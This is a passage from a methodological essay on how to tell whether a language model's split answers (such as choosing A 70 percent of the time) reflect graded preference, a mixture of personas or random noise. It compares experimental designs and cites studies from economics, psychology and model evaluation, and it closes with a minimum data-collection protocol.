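Researchers can also ask the factual question separately, such as "Which programme saves more lives?" If the model answers A 99 percent of the time but chooses A only 70 percent of the time, doubt about the facts is unlikely to explain the split. For the most capable models in Smolin and Wilder's study, one stated probability achieved over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. It was a much poorer summary for weak models.

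The factual question belongs in a fresh conversation, where the model can't see its earlier choice. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and asks how likely that answer is to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". That method suits a quiz, but after a preference question the model might adjust its account of the facts to fit the choice it can see.

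If the model reasons first, the researcher can copy its reasoning into two separate conversations and ask for the fact in one and the choice in the other. Suppose each question splits 70–30 overall. If the choice always follows the factual judgment, the two answers will agree for every piece of reasoning. If the two answers are unrelated, they will agree 58 percent of the time.

A third method is to vary the difficulty while holding the values fixed, as Enke and Graeber did with their lotteries. One version of the question could say that A saves 120 lives and B saves 100. Another could say that A saves five-eighths of 192 people and B saves four-sevenths of 175, which comes to the same numbers. If A's share is 98 percent in the first version and 70 percent in the second, the preference is firm and the arithmetic is probably causing the split. A share of 70 percent in both would suggest a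 cause other than arithmetic. The harder wording could also strengthen a habit such as picking the first option, so both versions need to appear in both orders.

The last remedy is to vary the stakes while holding the evidence and the difficulty fixed. Suppose that wrongly choosing B causes 10 deaths, and the researcher raises the number of deaths caused by wrongly choosing A. A model that is certain A is better should ignore this change, because it assigns zero probability to A being the wrong choice. The table compares this model with one that is 70 percent confident, assuming that both follow a logit model and start at 70–30.

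| Lives lost by wrongly choosing A | Certain that A is better, weak preference | 70% confident, stronger preference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 70% |
| 20 | 70% | 55% |
| 30 | 70% | 40% |
| 50 | 70% | 16% |

The model that is 70 percent confident in A becomes evenly split when wrongly choosing A would lose 7/3 as many lives as wrongly choosing B, or about 23 lives. We can therefore infer its confidence from the point where it switches. Raising both losses by the same factor would not distinguish the two models, because both would choose A more firmly.

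Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, used this design on 200 cases. In one, a model must decide whether to offer academic support to a student who may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so offering support is right whenever the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or 9.1 percent. They first asked for the probability alone, then presented the same evidence with five different pairs of costs.

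The small models the researchers tested often acted against their own stated probabilities. The models also changed those probabilities once the stakes appeared, although the evidence was the same. A shift in choices when the stakes change may therefore come from a changed belief, so anyone running such a test needs to ask for the probability again with each choice. Repeated estimates also vary by chance, so the researchers compared the changes with the variation from asking the same question several times.

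## Which experiments can tell the three readings apart?

Separating the three readings requires more data than the 70 percent share, such as how answers correlate with each other or how the share changes when the options change. The table compares six ways to collect such data. It uses the simplest form of each reading. Graded preference is a utility gap of 0.85 with fresh noise in every answer, the mixture is two firm personas with weights of 70 and 30 percent, and the noise reading is a firm preference for A in 40 percent of answers with a fair coin toss in the rest. The table also assumes that the prompt states the relevant facts, so that doubt about them doesn't affect the answers.

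| Design | Graded preference | Persona mixture | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask two related questions in one conversation, each with a 70% share | Both majority options in 49% of conversations | 70%, if the same personas favour both | 49%, or 55% if whole conversations are firm or random |
| Copy a conversation after a shared beginning and ask the same question in both copies | Answers match 58% of the time | Up to 100% | 58%, or 70% if the beginning settles whether the model tosses a coin |
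| Ask a person the same question twice in each block of trials | Answers differ in 42% of blocks | 0% | 42% |
| Add an option that everyone ranks last | Odds of A to B stay at 7 to 3 | Odds stay at 7 to 3 | Odds rise to 3 to 1 |
| Improve A in steps | A's share rises smoothly | Plateaus with jumps between them | A's share stays at 70% |
| Estimate preferences and errors together | One set of preferences with moderate precision predicts best | Several sets of preferences predict best | One set with many random choices predicts best |

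Experiments that link two answers can reveal a mixture of personas, but they give nearly the same result for a graded preference as for noise. Changing the options can distinguish a graded preference from noise, under assumptions that real models may not meet.

### Two questions in one conversation

In the first section's example, a model picked A over B and C over D, each 70 percent of the time. If its answers were independent, it would pick both A and C in 49 percent of conversations. If they came from firm personas, the figure could be as high as 70 percent, or as low as 40 percent if every persona that favours B also favours C. With about 25 conversations, a true figure of 70 percent is two standard errors from 49, but separating 55 from 49 by the same margin takes about 280.

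This test is weak because the model can see its first answer when it gives the second. Suppose a model with graded preferences follows A with C and B with D in half of conversations to stay consistent, and chooses independently in the other half. It then picks A and C in 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 59.5 percent of conversations, which looks like two partly overlapping personas. C's share is still 70 percent, so the first answer's influence on the second can't be detected from the separate shares.

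Alternation can hide personas in the same way. If two firm personas each switch sides on the second question 30 percent of the time, A and C occur together in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of conversations, as if the answers were independent. C's share also drops to 58 percent, so a researcher who also asks about C and D first would notice the drop. Models do alternate and fill quotas when they can see their earlier choices.

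Changing the letters and order of the options between the two questions guards against a model that merely repeats a letter, but not against one that picks the cautious option again to match its first answer. Typing the first answer into the model's turn doesn't help either, since under the mixture formula a typed answer shifts the persona weights as much as a sampled one. Nobody can tell from such a conversation whether the persona was there before the first answer or was created by it.

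### Copies of a conversation with a shared beginning

A better way to link two answers is to let the model write a passage, copy the conversation at that point, and ask each question in a separate copy. The model gives each answer without access to the other, so only the passage can connect them.

Let p_r be the probability of A after passage r. If the average over passages is 70 percent, two copies that both ask about A and B give the same answer with probability

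0.58 + 2 Var(p_r),

where 0.58 is 0.7² + 0.3², the rate for independent answers. Subtracting 0.58 from the observed rate and dividing by 0.42 gives the fraction of the variance that the passage fixed. If the answers match 79 percent of the time, the passage fixed half of it. This is the intraclass correlation again, with passages in place of personas. With different questions in the two copies, the model picks both A and C with probability 0.49 + Cov(p_r, q_r), where q_r is the probability of C after the passage.

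If the passage contains the model's reasoning about A and B, it may state the answer, and the copies will then agree whichever reading is right. A fairer test uses a passage that the model writes before seeing either question, such as a self-description or an essay on another subject, as long as it doesn't mention the choices.

Researchers have carried out parts of this design. Smolin and Wilder collected several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning, and Baldelli and colleagues asked about possible secret words in separate copies of a Hangman game. Those experiments concerned facts and hidden words. Using shared beginnings to test whether preferences are consistent with one another still seems to be only a proposal.

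Asking for a self-description changes the prompt, so the average share may move away from 70 percent, and the description can influence later answers more than the model's usual tendencies do. High agreement would show that something in the passage affected later answers, but this could be an argument, a belief or an emphasis within one character. Agreement across many questions the passage doesn't address would be harder to explain without a persona. Even then, the result would apply only to answers that follow some text, not to immediate one-letter answers.

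With a hundred passages and two copies of each, an agreement rate near 58 percent would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That sample would be large enough to detect firm personas but not a weak link.

### Repeated blocks in research on people

Psychologists can't copy a person halfway through an experiment, so they repeat questions within a session, with other questions in between. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) use this approach with a true-and-error model in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*. They assume that a person's answers within a block of trials follow the same true preferences, apart from random errors, and that these preferences may change between blocks.

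Suppose a person prefers A in a fraction t of the blocks, and each answer has an error rate e, whichever option the person prefers. A's share of the answers is then t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e. If the question appears twice in each block, the two answers differ in a fraction 2e(1 − e) of the blocks, regardless of t. We can therefore estimate e from how often the answers differ, then use e and A's share to find t. All three cases in the table have a 70–30 split.

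| Blocks in which the person truly prefers A | Error rate | A both times | One answer of each kind | B both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 75% | 10% | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| 70% | 0% | 70% | 0% | 30% |

The model separates lasting changes in preference from variation within a block. It can't distinguish between kinds of variation within a block, because it counts both a random choice and a choice between two almost equally preferred options as errors.

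Birnbaum developed this argument in a dispute over the triangle inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues had tested the inequality using only choice shares, treating a person's repeated answers as independent draws with fixed probabilities. Birnbaum objected that shares can hide cycles, just as pooling over wordings can. For example, a person who follows one cycle in 60 percent of blocks and the reverse cycle in the other 40 percent has cyclic preferences in every block, but the shares still satisfy the triangle inequality.

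In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended the use of shares. They applied an established test that counts how often a person's answer to the same pair changes from one presentation to the next. They ran 540 of these tests on the data from Regenwetter and colleagues, and about 3 percent were significant, no more than chance would produce. They also checked Birnbaum's two tests on simulated independent answers and found that the rate of false alarms depended on the underlying choice probabilities, and even on which option counted as a success. None of the 18 participants failed Birnbaum's tests on all three sets of gambles.

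The low rate of significant results is only limited evidence that answers are independent. The test looks at one pair of gambles at a time, so it can't detect whether answers to different pairs change together, as they would if a person's true preferences changed. Cha and colleagues also quote Birnbaum's report that some people reversed their answers to all 20 questions between two blocks, which would almost never happen if answers were independent.

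Cha and colleagues showed that a true-and-error model can also miss hidden cycles. Their proof covers a version with one true preference for the whole experiment. Birnbaum and Bahra let the true preference change between blocks, and their version can detect the cycles in the example because the person's two answers to a question would match in every block, whereas independent answers would match 52 percent of the time.

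A stronger, practical objection is that an experiment with 20 blocks yields only 20 patterns of answers, while ten pairs of gambles allow 1,024. People may also change gradually rather than between blocks. In *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)*, Birnbaum and Quan (2020) simulated data from 57 models, some of which broke the analysis's assumptions, and concluded that the analysis is robust to certain violations.

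Much of this dispute disappears for language models, because fresh conversations are independent. Starting several copies of a conversation with the same passage also meets the assumption that is hardest to satisfy with people, which is that errors are independent. If we treat each passage as a block and each copy as one presentation of the question, this assumption holds because no copy contains another copy's answer.

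### Adding an option that everyone ranks last

Suppose a language model chooses portfolio A 70% of the time and portfolio B 30% of the time, and a researcher adds a third portfolio that is worse than both. In a logit model, the odds of A to B depend only on the scores of A and B, so they stay at 7 to 3. They also stay at 7 to 3 in a mixture of personas with firm preferences and stable weights, because no persona prefers the third portfolio and each one chooses as before.

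The coin-tossing model does predict a change in the odds of A to B. If the 60 percent of answers that are random now spread evenly over three options, A gets 40 + 20 = 60 percent, and B and the new option get 20 percent each, so the odds rise to 3 to 1.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports this test for all twelve models in the portfolio study. The added portfolio always had a lower return and a higher risk than both others. If D is the change in the log-odds of choosing A over B, the stability index is 2/(1 + e^|D|), which equals 1 when the odds stay the same. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o scored 0.301 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.503.

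The next table shows how far some of these scores would move a 70–30 split if every comparison had the model's average index. The index doesn't measure direction, so A's share could move either way. The last column gives the change in log-odds divided by κ, which converts it to units of utility, each worth about one percentage point of return.

| Model | Index | The odds change by a factor of | A's share goes from 70% to | Change in utility units |
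|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 15.4 | 97% or 13% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.322 | 5.2 | 92% or 31% | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 5.1 | 92% or 31% | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 1.6 | 79% or 59% | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 1.2 | 73% or 67% | 4.1 |

Spreading the coin tosses over three options would give an index of 0.875. Eleven of the twelve models scored lower, so random answers of this kind can't account for most of the shifts. The results count against both fixed scores and fixed persona weights, but they don't distinguish graded preference from a mixture of personas, since the third option could change either the scores or which personas have the most weight.

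The index is also a poor guide to which model is most stable, because a large κ turns a small shift in utility into a large shift in odds. Gemma 4 has the worst index but the smallest shift in utility, less than half that of Llama 3.1 8B, which has the best index. These utility estimates are rough because they are converted from averages.

Buchanan and Foster suggest that position bias contributes to low stability scores. Gemma 4 and Qwen3 14B almost always pick one label when both portfolios are identical, and both have low scores. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite does the same and scored 0.802. Across all twelve models, the correlation between the stability index and how evenly a model chooses between identical portfolios is only about 0.24.

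Sampling error also lowers the index, because random changes in either direction count as instability. With 20 sampled answers to each version of a 70–30 question, a model whose odds never changed would score about 0.74 on average. This could lower the scores of the commercial models whose choices Buchanan and Foster had to sample, but not those of the models whose logits they read directly.

Adding a third option also changes the prompt's wording, since it now mentions three portfolios and three labels. A useful control would describe the third portfolio but say that it is no longer available. If the odds between A and B changed just as much, the extra text would be the likely cause. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of preference is not, and that this instability matters mainly near indifference. A 70–30 split is close enough to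 indifference for the shifts in the table to reverse it.

### Improving one option in steps

The table at the start of this section gives a separate prediction for each reading, but a model may combine all three. In that case, plateaus in the middle of the curve for A's share give the weights of the personas. Shares of 70, 80 and 100 percent, for instance, would mean that a persona with 10 percent of the weight switched to A first, followed by one with 20 percent.

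The top of the curve shows the rate of random answers. If A's share levels off at 95 percent however good A becomes, about 10 percent of answers are coin tosses. With a graded preference, one logit unit raises A's share from 70 to 86 percent, and a hundred answers at each step are usually enough to tell that rise from a plateau.

A smooth curve doesn't rule out personas, because many firm personas whose switching points follow a logistic distribution produce exactly the logit curve. A plateau doesn't prove there are personas either, because a single character may ignore small improvements and react only when a price drops below a round number. The researcher can check by improving something other than A's price, such as its quality. Plateaus caused by persona weights should reappear at the same heights, while those caused by round prices should not.

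Buchanan and Foster ran a related test, which they call continuity. They changed a portfolio step by step, from one the model ranked below a fixed alternative to one it ranked above. Every model passed, but passing only required the probability of choosing the portfolio to cross 50 percent. A single jump from 30 to 70 percent would pass, just as a smooth rise would.

Another part of their data is better suited to the question. For six open models, they compared a portfolio with a 10 percent return and a 30 percent standard deviation against every other portfolio on their grid. At each level of risk, this gives the share for the other portfolio, A, as its return rises from 2 to 18 percent in one-point steps. They used these comparisons to draw indifference curves, but the same data could also reveal plateaus. Their formula already fits the logit gaps closely, which makes a mixture of two or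 three firm personas unlikely for portfolio choices, since such a mixture would keep the gap at a few fixed levels.

With open models, a researcher can make an option more attractive without rewording it. Gilg and colleagues did this by steering Gemma's choices with their preference vector. A random direction of the same size had no effect. When both tasks were harmless and only one was steered, steering against it could reliably make the model choose the other, but steering in its favour helped only a little. They suggest that the model already values most harmless tasks highly.

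Because the results are averages over many pairs of tasks, the curve could look smooth even if each pair switched abruptly at a different intervention strength. Repeating the experiment a hundred times at each strength on one pair that the model splits 70–30 would show whether its choices shift gradually or abruptly. However, the intervention changes the model's internal state, so it could change which persona is active as well as how much that persona likes the task.

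### Estimating preferences and errors together

Researchers can fit one statistical model that contains both preferences and several kinds of error, instead of testing one prediction at a time. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) did this for Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each language model played three games with a scripted partner, and the prompt disclosed the partner's rule. In every round, the language model received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to contribute to a shared fund. Its choices affected its own earnings, its partner's earnings, the gap between the two, and an environmental score.

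The preference part of the fitted model gives each of these outcomes a weight. The error part has five parameters: how closely choices follow the utilities, how heavily the player discounts later rounds, how often it plans only one step ahead, whether it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses completely at random. Leaving out planning and repetition, a choice between two options follows

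P(A over B) = (1 − ε)/(1 + e^(−βΔ)) + ε/2,

where Δ is the difference in utility, β is the precision and ε is the rate of random choices.

Several combinations of βΔ and the rate of random choices give A a 70 percent share. With no random choices, βΔ is 0.85. If 30 percent of choices are random, βΔ has to be 1.30, and if 60 percent are random, the rest must always go to A. As the stakes grow, A's share approaches 100 percent in the first case and 85 percent in the second, and stays at 70 percent in the third. Abels and colleagues therefore varied the stakes, using 500 scenarios for each game. They repeated 100 of them ten times each to see how much the choices varied.

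They also gave the models 23 persona instructions with definite priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They estimated the parameters on three quarters of the scenarios and tested the predictions on the remaining quarter. Fixing the preferences at the instructed values and fitting only the errors gave worse predictions than fitting both, on all six measures and in all three games. Fitting the preferences but assuming nearly perfect decisions also gave worse predictions on most measures. The fitted preferences and the fitted errors therefore both help to explain the choices.

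Abels and colleagues then used the parameters from one game to predict choices in another without refitting. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly. One exception was Muse, whose choices in the common-pool resource game poorly predicted its choices in the public goods game.

Preferences measured in simple choice tests transferred less well to the games. In 15 such tests, models without a persona gave a partner's earnings about as much weight as their own, but in the games they gave the partner's earnings almost no weight. The difference remained in the final round, so trouble with planning ahead can't fully explain it. A 70–30 split on a simple forced choice may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model does in a game, even if researchers have correctly separated preference from error.

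The method doesn't yet test the persona reading. It fits one set of preferences for each combination of model, instruction and game. If the answers came from two personas with firm preferences, much of their disagreement would show up in the fit as low precision or random choice. A direct test would add a second set of preferences and check whether it improves predictions for new scenarios.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and errors jointly doesn't guarantee a unique division between them. Their starting assumptions favour nearly optimal decisions, so when two explanations fit the data equally well, the estimates tend to attribute the choices to preferences. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which also makes the choices look more precise than they would at 1. They used only one wording for each game and each persona, so we can't tell from the study how much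 the estimates depend on the wording.

### A minimum protocol

Few studies will have room for all six designs. A study of choice shares can still collect its data in a way that lets other researchers test the readings later:

1. State the readout. For label probabilities, report how much probability the labels held before rescaling. For answers after reasoning, keep the full text of every run.
2. Sample at a temperature of 1 without truncation, and report any settings that the provider fixes or hides, along with the exact model version and the reasoning effort. If answers can be invalid, report how many were. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster kept a temperature setting only if at least 95 percent of the replies in a first batch were valid.
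3. Vary the order and labels of the options, and ask every question in a fresh conversation. Foster's 12 versions of each prompt are a reasonable model.
4. Collect about 40 answers per version. With 12 versions this makes 480 answers, and the 95 percent margin of error near an even split is 4.5 percentage points. With 10 answers per version, as Foster collected from commercial models, it is about 9 points. Neither margin covers the change that a thirteenth wording might bring.
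5. Publish every answer with its prompt version, option order and conversation, since an average can make near-certain choices look like mixing. If the model answered several questions in one conversation, keep those answers linked and in order.
6. Include at least one design that can separate the readings. For answers after reasoning, this could be a hundred shared beginnings with two copies each. For one-letter answers, it could be seven steps of improvement in A, in both orders, with a hundred answers each. That makes 1,400 answers for one pair of options, although with downloadable weights a researcher can read the label probabilities from just 14 prompts.
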